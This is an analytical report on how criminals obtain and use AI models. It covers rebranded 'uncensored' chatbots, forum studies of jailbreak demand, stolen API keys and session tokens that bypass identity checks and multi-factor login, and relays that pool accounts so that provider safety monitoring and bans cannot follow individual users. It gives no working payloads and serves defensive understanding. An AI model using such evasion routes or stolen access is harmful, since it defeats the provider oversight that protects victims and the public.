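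The phishing was not very convincing either. In an online survey with 83 valid responses, people correctly identified 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of older ones written by humans. For websites the figures were 73% and 58%. (The participants were rather suspicious in general, and took more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing too.)

Some of these results probably make the products look better than they are. The tests mainly measured the form of the output, and when two security professionals reviewed 30 samples of code that had passed, they found that four were harmless. The study also included free chatbots only if they had given at least one usable answer to a malicious request. But the products ran on GPT‑3.5, older OpenAI models or small open ones, so their failures are weak evidence of how a wrapper around a model from 2026 would perform.

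### What has changed since

In 2023 new brands appeared almost weekly. By the end of 2025, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho, that had stopped and a handful of sellers had lasted. But in June 2026 Rapid7 still found many short-lived products and much rebranding and deception. According to both surveys, the basic product has not changed much. Sellers compete on packaging, such as subscriptions, private support and promises to keep fewer logs.

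Buyers now use these products for more routine tasks. Rapid7 describes criminals using AI to draft scam letters, translate messages to victims, correct code and sort through stolen files. None of this requires a special criminal model, and people with little to spend often use free tools or stolen access to legitimate services. Those who pay thousands are buying a reliable operator and a system that connects to their other tools, such as phishing kits.

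Prices now cover a wider range than in 2023. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports that subscriptions to AI attack tools start at $8.

| Date | Price | Product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5 to $199 | AI services on underground markets, mostly by monthly subscription | Lin and colleagues |
| End of 2025 | $300 a month | "Local" model that ran on commercial ones | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
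| June 2026 | $6 to $990 a month | Uncensored models | BI.ZONE |
| June 2026 | A few dozen dollars to thousands | From small chatbots to professional systems | Rapid7 |
| August 2026 | $8 | Subscription to AI attack tools | Antipov |
| December 2026 | $60 to $700 | Ordinary models sold as hacking tools | Коммерсантъ |

These figures come from different products, so they don't show whether any one thing has become cheaper or dearer.

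Uncensored models were still poor at producing complete tools in mid-2026. BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones, and none could produce a tool that was ready to use. The best scripts had a sound structure, but their critical parts were broken or worked only partly, and the worst did not run. BI.ZONE concluded that such a model could save an experienced criminal time but could not make up for a novice's lack of skill. There may be exceptions, as *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found one subscription service capable of generating malware. Its seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

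### Two studies of what forum users say

Two academic teams have tried to find out whether AI is changing how criminals work by reading what they write to each other.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched for AI-related words in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels going back over 15 years. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, then used software to group them into 122 topics by the similarity of their text. Eleven of the topics concerned AI, and none of these drew more than 100 new threads in any month.

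The team examined 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They picked 300 of the threads at random and 300 from across the topics, and used an open-weight model to select the other 2,603 by searching for talk of AI-assisted programming. The model's selection alone would have misled them, because it was full of long, detailed threads about programming with AI. The random samples showed that such programming was a fairly small part of what forum users did.

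Dupont and colleagues looked at fewer conversations, but some of their forums admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting, whereas anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge collection. They worked with Flare, a company that monitors the underground and employs one of the three researchers. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 for a question about malicious uses of AI. The researchers reviewed a summary of each thread and kept 163 conversations, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about pornographic images, automated cryptocurrency trading and bare lists of free tools, then labelled the themes by hand.

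Both teams found that criminals were curious about AI, but saw few signs that it had transformed their work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or write a meaningfully better attack program. People reported success with routine programming, but often for their day jobs or hobbies. AI made more difference to schemes that already relied on volume, such as ad-funded websites full of junk text, networks of fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use was still experimental in the first half of 2025. They too thought AI was more promising for fraud and deception than for writing malware.

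Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026. They still report in their abstract little evidence of widespread disruption in the technical side of cybercrime.

### Why forum users hold back

If criminals have been slow to benefit from AI, access controls may be part of the reason. The two studies suggest safeguards, cost, distrust and lack of need as possible causes.

The evidence on safeguards is fairly encouraging for providers. Hughes and colleagues report that users had early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated from late 2024, when working methods became hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Users began sharing jailbreaks for downloaded models instead. These jailbreaks keep working, but users found the models slower and much less capable, and running them takes expensive hardware. The researchers had expected to be critical and were somewhat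 surprised to find "compelling evidence" that safeguards hinder large-scale use by novices. A determined person can still get past the safeguards, but having to do so repeatedly makes it harder to build a business on jailbroken models.

They found further support in the price of faked nude pictures of real women, which one forum user was selling in 2023 for $1 each or $75 for 90. That customers paid for them suggests that most people could not easily make such pictures themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking these prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

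Dupont and colleagues also found that users put a lot of effort into jailbreaks, which made up 12.8% of the themes they recorded. Users considered Claude hard to jailbreak and DeepSeek's models more compliant. Many liked open-weight models because they had fewer restrictions and no provider could monitor their use, but thought commercial models performed better.

Both studies mention cost, mostly as a reason users look for cheaper access. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts, as well as users who kept reaching their usage limits and wanted cheap premium subscriptions. Running a model at home also costs money. When one user in Dupont and colleagues' sample asked about building a malware-writing model with a single graphics card, another replied that it would take months or years. People seem to respond to the expense more by turning to stolen or shared accounts than by giving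 up on AI.

Distrust is more prominent in the conversations Dupont and colleagues studied. Concerns made up 17.6% of the material. About half were doubts that AI was very useful. Others were complaints that it was filling the forums with rubbish, or worries about getting caught. Experienced users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic helped the police, and warned each other that nothing typed into a chatbot was private. They were just as wary of criminal AI services, which might be police traps or contain a hidden way for the seller to steal from customers. Forum users mentioned 27 criminal products, 21 of them only once or twice.

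Some sellers have admitted the scepticism is justified. In a post that Hughes and colleagues reproduce in altered wording, people who said they had developed one much-publicised service called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get similar or better results without them.

Hughes and colleagues give most weight to the explanation that criminals have little need for chatbots. Technical skill earns respect on the forums, but most cybercrime requires little of it. Criminals reuse scripts, website templates and attack programs that others have made, and their harder problems are finding customers, managing the business and getting the money out. Novices get more from a ready-made script than from a chatbot whose mistakes they can't recognise. Many also want company and status, which a chatbot can't provide. People who can already program do benefit from chatbots,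 but they tend to ask ordinary programming questions, which no safeguard would block.

If safeguards are the main thing holding forum users back, a good open-weight model without them would lead to much more crime. If most forum users have little use for a stronger model, its arrival would change less, and providers' controls are preventing less crime now than the talk about jailbreaks suggests. Both studies give some support to each explanation, but neither was designed to separate them.

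### What forum posts leave out

Criminals' demand for jailbreaks looks like good evidence that access controls work. Of the more than 7,400 AI-related posts that BI.ZONE analysed, over 77% were about avoiding the restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack. Discussion of jailbreaks rose sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the release of several strong public models, including Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2. Many criminals therefore seem to want the newest mainstream models and to find their restrictions a nuisance.

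But the number of complaints doesn't measure how much crime the restrictions prevent. Someone who gets past a safeguard in ten minutes may complain about it as often as someone who gives up. The number also depends heavily on what researchers count. BI.ZONE's 77% and Dupont and colleagues' 12.8% differ partly because BI.ZONE counted posts, and a popular jailbreak thread can contain hundreds of short ones. Dupont and colleagues counted themes in a small, carefully chosen set of conversations, before the surge at the end of 2025. The reports that jailbreaks now fail within days are better evidence because they describe what happened when people tried to use them.

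High prices for "uncensored" models are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that buyers think it is worth paying to avoid safeguards, but when the product is an ordinary model in disguise, the price reflects only the buyer's belief and the seller's willingness to deceive.

Skilled criminals are probably also missing from this evidence. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that forum users have good reasons to keep a profitable method to themselves, and some of the posts the researchers read may have come from undercover security analysts. Sophos likewise suspects that some criminals are testing AI without discussing it.

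Hughes and colleagues reply that when a technique works, guides and paid services based on it normally start to appear on the forums, and that they found hardly any for AI. This argument is persuasive for the small-scale crime that the forums mostly support, but less persuasive for a ransomware group with its own programmers, which has no reason to sell its methods to beginners.

A fall in the number of posts about a use of AI is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that people were disappointed or that the technique became routine. Talk of dedicated criminal models has declined since early 2024, which Hughes and colleagues link to disappointment. Talk of using AI to write articles for junk websites has also declined, but they suspect this is because people no longer needed advice. Users had reported success with the articles but not with the criminal models, which supports the distinction.

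Security companies have a different bias, since alarm helps to sell their products. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon about a surge in AI crime tools. BI.ZONE, which recommends its own AI product in the same piece, says that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and then tripled in early 2026. Growth rates like these can look dramatic when the starting number is small. Dupont and colleagues give a worse example. A report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, and experienced security professionals quickly discredited it.

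The companies' detailed findings are often much less alarming than their headlines. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the barrier to entry has collapsed, but they doubt that many malware groups will adopt programs that generate their own code. BI.ZONE tested uncensored models and found them disappointing. That finding is easier to believe because BI.ZONE sells protection against AI attacks and had little reason to invent it.

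Some of the remaining disagreement comes from looking at different crimes. Rapid7 says that AI lowers the skill a criminal needs, while Hughes and colleagues say that it has barely done so, and both could be right. Rapid7's main examples are fraud and persuasion, where fluent writing in a foreign language is a real help. Hughes and colleagues mainly discuss programming, where a beginner still has to notice when the code is wrong.

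Timing also explains some of it. The forum users who dismissed AI-written code in early 2025 were talking about models several generations older than those providers now restrict, so their complaints may no longer apply. Since January 2026, Sophos has noticed more offers to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for others. Several of the people making these offers were already known for recruiting programmers and fraudsters. A group that hires such a specialist does not need to learn to use AI from a forum, and its work might never appear in a study of forum posts.

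## How do stolen keys and accounts get past identity checks?

A criminal who wants a frontier model, rather than an older one rebranded to sound dangerous, can use someone else's account. The thief faces no identity check because the victim has already passed it.

### Why the check misses the thief

After enrolment, a provider's systems mostly check for valid credentials. A program sends an API key with each request, and a browser sends a session token, which the website issues at login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Someone who steals a key or token can often use the account without going through the identity check.

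A stolen session also bypasses multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity (often a code on a phone) that many companies require at login. According to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), the victim supplied that proof before the theft, and the thief never reaches the login page. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login systems.

Credentials for a company's cloud account can be worth more than a stolen AI key or user account. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several break-ins the victim had never switched on any AI service, so the intruders did. Business Standard describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which the cloud service at first refused to let the intruder use AI models. The intruder obtained wider permissions and then completed the access requirements from the victim's administrative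 console. The requirements did little to stop the intruder because the request appeared to come from the victim.

Stricter identity checks would not stop criminals from using stolen keys and accounts. If a provider required a passport from every customer, its records would identify the owner of a stolen account but not the criminal using it. Stricter checks might also make stolen accounts more valuable, since criminals who can no longer open false accounts have more reason to steal genuine ones.

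### From a warning to a trade

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The name combines LLM, short for large language model (the kind behind chatbots), with cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig's worst-case estimate at the time was $46,000 a day (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). By November 2026, Google was reporting actual victims with charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

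*LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), also from Sysdig, describes how attackers began to pool several victims' accounts behind a single service, so that users never saw the stolen credentials. The attackers added new models quickly, offering DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. By early 2026, Morin considered the trade an industrialised marketplace where customers could buy access without any technical skill.

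The trade has since become more specialised. Google's investigators found that some groups break into companies while others run relays, which pass customers' requests to a provider through accounts the relay controls. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking. One likely reason is that a hijacked AI account can make money faster than a hijacked computer mining cryptocurrency, because it can serve a great many paying customers within hours.

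### What investigators have counted

The evidence comes from decoys, from stolen data and from work with victims, and each kind measures something different.

Pillar Security, an AI security company, put decoy servers on the internet that looked like carelessly exposed AI systems and recorded who tried to use them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, which implies about five weeks of recording. It describes a supply chain in which automated scanners searched for open servers, a second system tested them, typically two to eight hours later, and a marketplace resold access to models from more than 30 providers.

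The experiment shows how quickly criminals find an open server, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models. The decoys imitated servers that organisations run for themselves, so criminals had no provider's identity check to get past. The sessions were also only attempts, and by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign to find links between AI systems and companies' files or databases, apparently to get further into the companies' networks.

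Okta examined credentials that criminals had already stolen. On 2 August 2026 somebody released 7 gigabytes of data on a messaging channel, which malware had stolen from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. Kirk reports that the data contained thousands of unexpired sessions for major technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. This is direct evidence that usable credentials circulate among criminals, but a single batch doesn't show how common such thefts are. Not every session gives access to a paid AI account, either, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon use one login for many services. The owner of a stolen Google session may never have paid for an AI model.

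The largest losses appear in incident-response cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes several that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. The intruders most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential.

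*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most expensive case. A thief who supplied a relay with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim was charged nearly $1 million, though it is not entirely clear that the whole sum came from those eight hours. The relay sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded from this gap that the relay could make a profit only with stolen keys. The victim's bill supports that conclusion, since the relay would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover it.

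Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen criminals connect exposed credentials to a relay within minutes. Unit 42 and Okta also each report charges of nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft. None of the three reports names the company, so these could be three victims or the same one.

Smaller sums can do more harm to smaller organisations. KPMG cites a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month and was charged more than $82,000 in 48 hours, over 450 times its normal monthly bill. Some victims also take a long time to notice the intrusion. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says a company that has just installed a lot of AI systems expects its usage to rise, so an intruder's usage is harder to spot.

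These cases are worse than the typical theft, because companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when something has gone badly wrong. The bills are also a poor measure of crime committed with AI. In the CrowdStrike case, the hijacked account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed it down, and many seemed to come from a reseller's customers. According to Unit 42, many relay customers are developers who want cheap access. A million dollars of stolen usage may therefore include a lot of ordinary programming, along with an unknown amount of fraud and hacking.

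### Stolen access inside attack tools

Some criminals do use stolen access for attacks. Bitsight, another security company, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that one seller offered an automated hacking tool with no model of its own. The buyer sets a budget and supplies a list of targets and stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, whose owners pay for the scans.

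The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Those figures came from the tool's own display, and Bitsight could not verify them. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That is a fair point, but a scanner's findings can range from serious flaws to trivial ones.

A stolen key changes who pays and whose name is on the account, but the request still goes to the same model with the same safeguards. A buyer would also need a jailbreak, or would have to stick to requests that look like ordinary security work. Pogorelec's further claim that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training therefore seems too strong.

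Sysdig captured a similar tool in operation on 12 June 2026, when someone connected an automated attack program to an open-weight model on an exposed server that Sysdig could observe. The program sent its full instructions with every request, so Clark could reconstruct its design. The model identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to test them and chose the next step. The user kept adding stages during a session of about eight and a half hours, and returned two days later with all of them in place.

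Every target was on a private practice network, and Clark accepts that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The program's settings named three commercial models, which suggests that the user had switched from paid services to free computing. The case is good evidence that theft makes attack tools cheaper to develop. It is not evidence that thieves get the best models, because this server had no identity check and no frontier model.

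Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* describes a case from Google's September report on AI misuse. A financially motivated attacker took over a company's cloud systems and ran an automated attack framework on them. In under six hours, the framework launched a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials. The attacker stole the computing power, but it is unclear whether they also stole access to the chatbot that helped direct the attack.

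### What the prices suggest

Prices are useful evidence because they reflect how hard it is for criminals to get something. Sellers of stolen or otherwise illicit AI access have offered very different terms:

| What was on sale | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others | Up to 97% off | 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* |
| Discounted AI access | Sometimes 70% to 90% off | Kirk |
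| Models from more than 30 providers | 40% to 60% off | Cohen and Fogel |
| Unlimited use of advanced models | About $60 a month | Markovic |
| A ChatGPT Plus account shared with its owner | From $6.99 a month | eSentire |

The largest discounts suggest that supply is plentiful. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost about $200 a month, so a 97% discount would cut the price to $6. A seller with few accounts and many buyers would have no reason to charge so little. 龙 reports that some sellers also promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account, which would be hard to do if replacements were scarce.

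A low price can also reflect unreliable access. The relay in Google's most costly case announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Buyers who expect interruptions will pay less, and those who pay for a shared account can lose access if the owner changes the password.

Not all of the discounts come from theft. Some resellers collect free trial credits through fake sign-ups, and others sell access to open-weight models. Bitsight found one reseller charging $0.053 for input to an open-weight model when its developer charged $1.12 for the same amount, a discount of about 95%. Running that model doesn't require a stolen key, so the price is weak evidence about stolen frontier accounts.

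Marketplace prices for compromised accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises Google's September report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google links the increase to growing demand. Prices would also rise if providers and their customers became better at stopping theft, because fewer stolen accounts would be for sale, so the increase alone does not show that access controls are working.

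The number of accounts sold would help show why prices rose. Fewer sales would suggest tighter supply, while more would suggest stronger demand. The average price may also have risen because thieves sold a larger share of premium accounts, even if each type costs the same as before.

Even if prices doubled, stolen access would still be cheap. The $6 account would cost $12, still a 94% discount. The increase would do little to deter a criminal who needs one account, though it might hurt a reseller who needs hundreds.

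### Cheap computing for attackers

In an interview with the Financial Times, Hultquist argued that the low prices give criminals an advantage, because they get computing power for much less while defenders pay full price to protect themselves, 龙 reports. Some criminal and state-backed groups also install their own models on hacked company servers, so the victim pays for the machines. In November, Hultquist warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks", Sugue reports.

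Criminals with stolen keys may have a worse model than defenders, but they can run it far more often because they don't pay for it. A company that pays for every scan of its code has to decide when to stop, while an attacker with a stolen key can continue until someone cancels the key. This objection differs from the usual one, that criminals will get models as good as those of defenders.

Stolen computing helps most with large automated campaigns, because they need the most computing. A fraudster who drafts a few dozen letters a day would spend very little even at full price. The tool that Sysdig captured made hundreds of model calls for each attack, so running it against thousands of targets could become expensive.

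Hultquist's comparison is also a little too simple. Some defenders pay nothing, since Anthropic and OpenAI have committed large sums in credits and subsidised access, but those subsidies go to chosen groups, and most companies still pay the list price. Attackers have to cope with keys that stop working when they need them. Those who can tolerate the interruptions probably do have a cost advantage, and they would keep it even if defenders always had the better model.

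### Stolen access and stolen permission

Someone who steals an ordinary account gains access only to the ordinary model, with the same safeguards the victim had. The provider can still detect suspicious requests and ban the account. A ban does less good than usual, though, because the thief loses something that cost a few dollars while the victim may lose a working service. Investigators who trace an attack to the account will also find the victim first.

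A verified defender's account may also allow things that the provider forbids to everyone else, and how much it allows depends on the tier. When OpenAI reduced refusals for verified defenders on GPT‑5.5, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. A thief with one of those accounts would have met fewer refusals, but would not have had an unrestricted model. The most permissive accounts are more dangerous if stolen, because a model such as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber refuses very little.

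METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses some keys for models that anyone can buy and others for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards (METR, 2026). In March 2026 an attacker stole a key of the first kind from a researcher's experimental server, which a programming error had left open to the internet, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive keys, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached them. METR had deliberately kept those keys behind separate barriers, so a careless mistake with one kind of key did not expose the other. METR was slow to notice the theft because its own experiments use enormous amounts of AI, and because the provider had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it.

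Two months later a more determined group attacked METR. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. During the same period METR had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to anyone who found a particular bug, but it found no evidence that the attackers did so or took any private data. Someone had warned METR that the hackers appeared to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. If the warning was right, criminals already see organisations with special access as worth attacking.

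The closest documented case to a theft of authorized access happened at Anthropic in April 2026. A few users of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's credentials and information from a leak at another company, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

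The users did not carry out cyberattacks with the model and reportedly gave it harmless tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used it continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems.

The credentials belonged to a member of the group, so this was less like theft than like an employee letting friends into the building. But outsiders reached one of the most restricted models in the world on its first day without passing Anthropic's selection process, and they were not stopped for some time. Anthropic had worried about what criminals might do with Mythos, and it was luck that this group behaved well.

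As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a criminal taking over a verified defender's account and using its extra permissions in an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most permissive programmes are new and both the provider and the defender might prefer to keep such a theft quiet. The theft would also be hard to spot, because the thief's requests could look just like the defender's.

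### What passkeys, caps and address limits can do

Most of the remedies are ordinary security measures, but they do not work equally well against both kinds of theft.

Passkeys protect both ordinary and verified accounts by making it much harder to steal a login with a fake website. Okta also has not seen passkeys in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracks. But the website issues a session token after the user signs in, and malware on the user's computer may be able to copy it however secure the login was. Kirk therefore recommends that companies watch for sessions that suddenly appear in a different setting and end them everywhere at once. Okta sells a service that does this. Passkeys also don't protect API keys, which programs use without signing in.

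Spending caps are the simplest protection against resale. Many providers set no limit on usage and bill for it later, because they don't want to interrupt a customer's work. With a cap of $500, the three-person team in Mexico would have lost roughly $500 instead of $82,000, and the key would have been much less useful to a relay. Sugue reports that Google also recommends quotas for each model. But an intruder who controls an administrator's account can remove a cap. METR could not have set one, because the provider offered no way to limit that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

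Usage caps are much less effective against someone who steals a defender's permissions than against a relay. A relay needs hundreds of thousands of calls, but a thief who wants a single working attack program may need only a few hundred, which could easily fit within the defender's normal allowance. For these accounts, the content of the thief's requests matters more than the number.

If a key works only from the company's own internet addresses, a thief elsewhere can't use it, whether it gives access to an ordinary model or a permissive one. OpenAI applies this limit to GPT‑6 Cyber by default. The limit fails when an intruder is already inside the company's systems and can send requests from an approved address. This is a real concern because many of the thefts that Google investigated began with a break-in to the victim's cloud account.

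Keys that expire also limit the damage, but their lifetimes have to be short. Anthropic's seven-day limit would have shortened the three-week theft at METR. It would not have affected the thief who made half a million calls in eight hours, or criminals who connect a key to a relay within minutes. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-lived credentials and restricting where they work.

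Providers increasingly require such measures for vetted customers. For everyone else they are mostly optional, which may partly explain why ordinary access is so cheap on the underground market. Unit 42 warns that victims have very little recourse to recover what the AI services bill them, so a provider may lose less from a theft than the customer whose key was stolen, and have less incentive to prevent it. A default cap would protect customers who never think about their settings, but it would occasionally stop a legitimate job halfway through.

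## How does resale hide who is using a model?

Many relays fill their pools with accounts that somebody opened to collect free credit, or with paid subscriptions that they split among several customers, so a relay doesn't need stolen keys. Wherever the accounts come from, the provider sees only the accounts and not the people sending the requests.

### How a relay makes money

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing such services, describes how they work. The relay gives each customer a key, and the customer sends requests to the relay instead of the provider. The relay checks the key, picks a provider account from its pool, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. It then returns the answer and records the customer's usage. It also spreads requests across accounts so that none exceeds its limits, and switches to another account when one fails.

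None of this is illicit in itself. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that most relays run on legitimate open-source software that distributes requests across several accounts.

The trade is large in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a chain of specialists. Some supply accounts or ways to pay, others run the relays, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one relay, that relay's suppliers and customers can move to another within hours.

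Relays in this market usually charge about one yuan (roughly 14 US cents) for usage that officially costs a dollar. Qian gives three explanations for such low prices. First, relays get access cheaply through free credits, unused allowances, student and business discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions that cost far less than paying per request for the same usage. Some accounts are also paid for with stolen cards, though nobody knows how many. Second, relays may secretly substitute a cheaper model or run up the customer's usage. Third, they can sell customers' requests and the answers as training data. Some Chinese developers say the real profit comes from selling this data, but Qian could not confirm that relays do so systematically.

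Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a small relay that pooled cloud accounts that came with $100 in free credit, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another relay, which said it used credits meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000 users.

Collecting free credit on a large scale requires many accounts, and software can automate much of the sign-up process. Kirk reports that a company offering free trials of an AI video service received more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts in one month from 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address. (Okta's longer report gives dates three years apart for the same figures, apparently a misprint.) The case shows how automated sign-up fraud has become, but not how many frontier chatbot accounts it produces, because the figures count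 attempts and the company did not sell a frontier chatbot.

### What the provider can still see

An identity check shows at most who opened a pooled account, not who sent a particular request. The internet address the request comes from does not help much either, because it belongs to the relay.

Pooling also makes it harder to follow a user's behaviour over time. Suppose a relay spreads requests at random over 500 accounts, and one customer sends 200 requests that together reveal a planned break-in. Each account would receive, on average, fewer than one of those requests among thousands from other people, so no account's history would look especially suspicious.

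Real relays hide a little less than that. Many keep a customer's session on one account, and AI agents normally resend the conversation so far with each new request, so a classifier can still scan the whole of a long conversation. The model's ordinary refusals also still apply. The provider mainly loses the ability to tell that separate conversations come from the same person, and to ban that person, because if it closes the account, the relay moves the customer to another.

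State-linked hackers have built their own pools of accounts. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two China-linked groups. One had tried to use a program that automatically opens premium accounts. The other, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google warned that pooling can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring and protect an operation from bans. It said criminals were seeking access in similar ways, but it described no criminal case in detail.

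Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger pool, in which one relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed traffic from AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic still traced the copying to three companies, and in one case to particular researchers, by using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms.

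So a provider can sometimes detect customers who use a relay. But those companies were unusually easy to notice because they made more than 16 million exchanges, which often repeated the same few kinds of task. A criminal who sends a few hundred varied requests leaves the provider far less evidence.

### Authorised resellers, grey-market relays and criminal sellers

Some resale is legitimate. Cloud platforms sell access to other companies' models under contract, and some services offer many providers' models through one account. The provider may still not know the end user, but it knows the reseller, a registered company that can keep records and lose its contract.

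Grey-market relays sell access in violation of the provider's terms, often to people in countries the provider doesn't serve. They sometimes break local law too. China, for example, requires AI services to register, but Qian says most relays don't and go unpunished as long as they stay small. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and companies.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that many of these customers have ordinary motives. The researchers looked for unofficial services, which they call shadow APIs, in the published code of academic papers. They began with 2,113 papers from two major AI conferences. Of the 92 that used commercial language models, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code for those services' addresses, and repeated the search with each new service they found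 until nothing new appeared. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

Criminal sellers get their accounts through theft or payment fraud, or advertise to people who want to commit crimes. There is no clear line between them and grey-market sellers. A relay that serves mostly students may use some accounts bought with stolen cards, and a fraudster can buy access from the same relay without giving a reason.

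It would therefore be a mistake to treat the size of the market as a measure of crime. skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, quotes a study by the researcher Matt Lenhard, who found that the ten busiest relays he tracked received 3.6 million visits a month between them. There were price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, and one directory held a daily lottery for API keys. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but the figures come to 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.)

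Lenhard identified three main uses: saving money, getting around geographical restrictions, and distillation. Hacking and fraud were not among them. But Willison points out that the main source was a single Chinese-language forum thread, and people planning a crime had little reason to mention it there. Visit counts also don't measure the number of customers, since one programmer comparing prices could account for dozens of visits.

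Even if criminals are a small minority of a reseller's customers, the other customers give them cover. A fraudster's requests are much harder to pick out when they are mixed with requests from a thousand students than with requests from a thousand other fraudsters.

### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, although Qian writes that they tested all 17. They tried eight models on each service, for a total of 24 combinations, and compared the answers with those from the official services. The questions covered mathematics, science, medicine and law.

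The researchers used fingerprinting to find out which model was answering. They sent a fixed set of questions and compared the style and content of the replies with a reference collection from known models. They checked the method on six test servers of their own, three of which secretly ran a different model from the one advertised. The method was right 96% of the time, and 3% of the time it wrongly flagged a server that was running the advertised model.

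Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched a different model from the one on sale. Another three matched the right model but differed from it considerably. A 3% rate of false accusations would produce fewer than one false match in 24 on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11.

The fingerprints are weaker evidence of which model replaced the original. The "GPT‑5" models on two services most resembled GLM‑4‑9B, a small open-weight model that should be far worse than GPT‑5 at competition mathematics. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official model on a hard mathematics test. The method had probably detected a real difference, but the services may not have been running GLM‑4‑9B.

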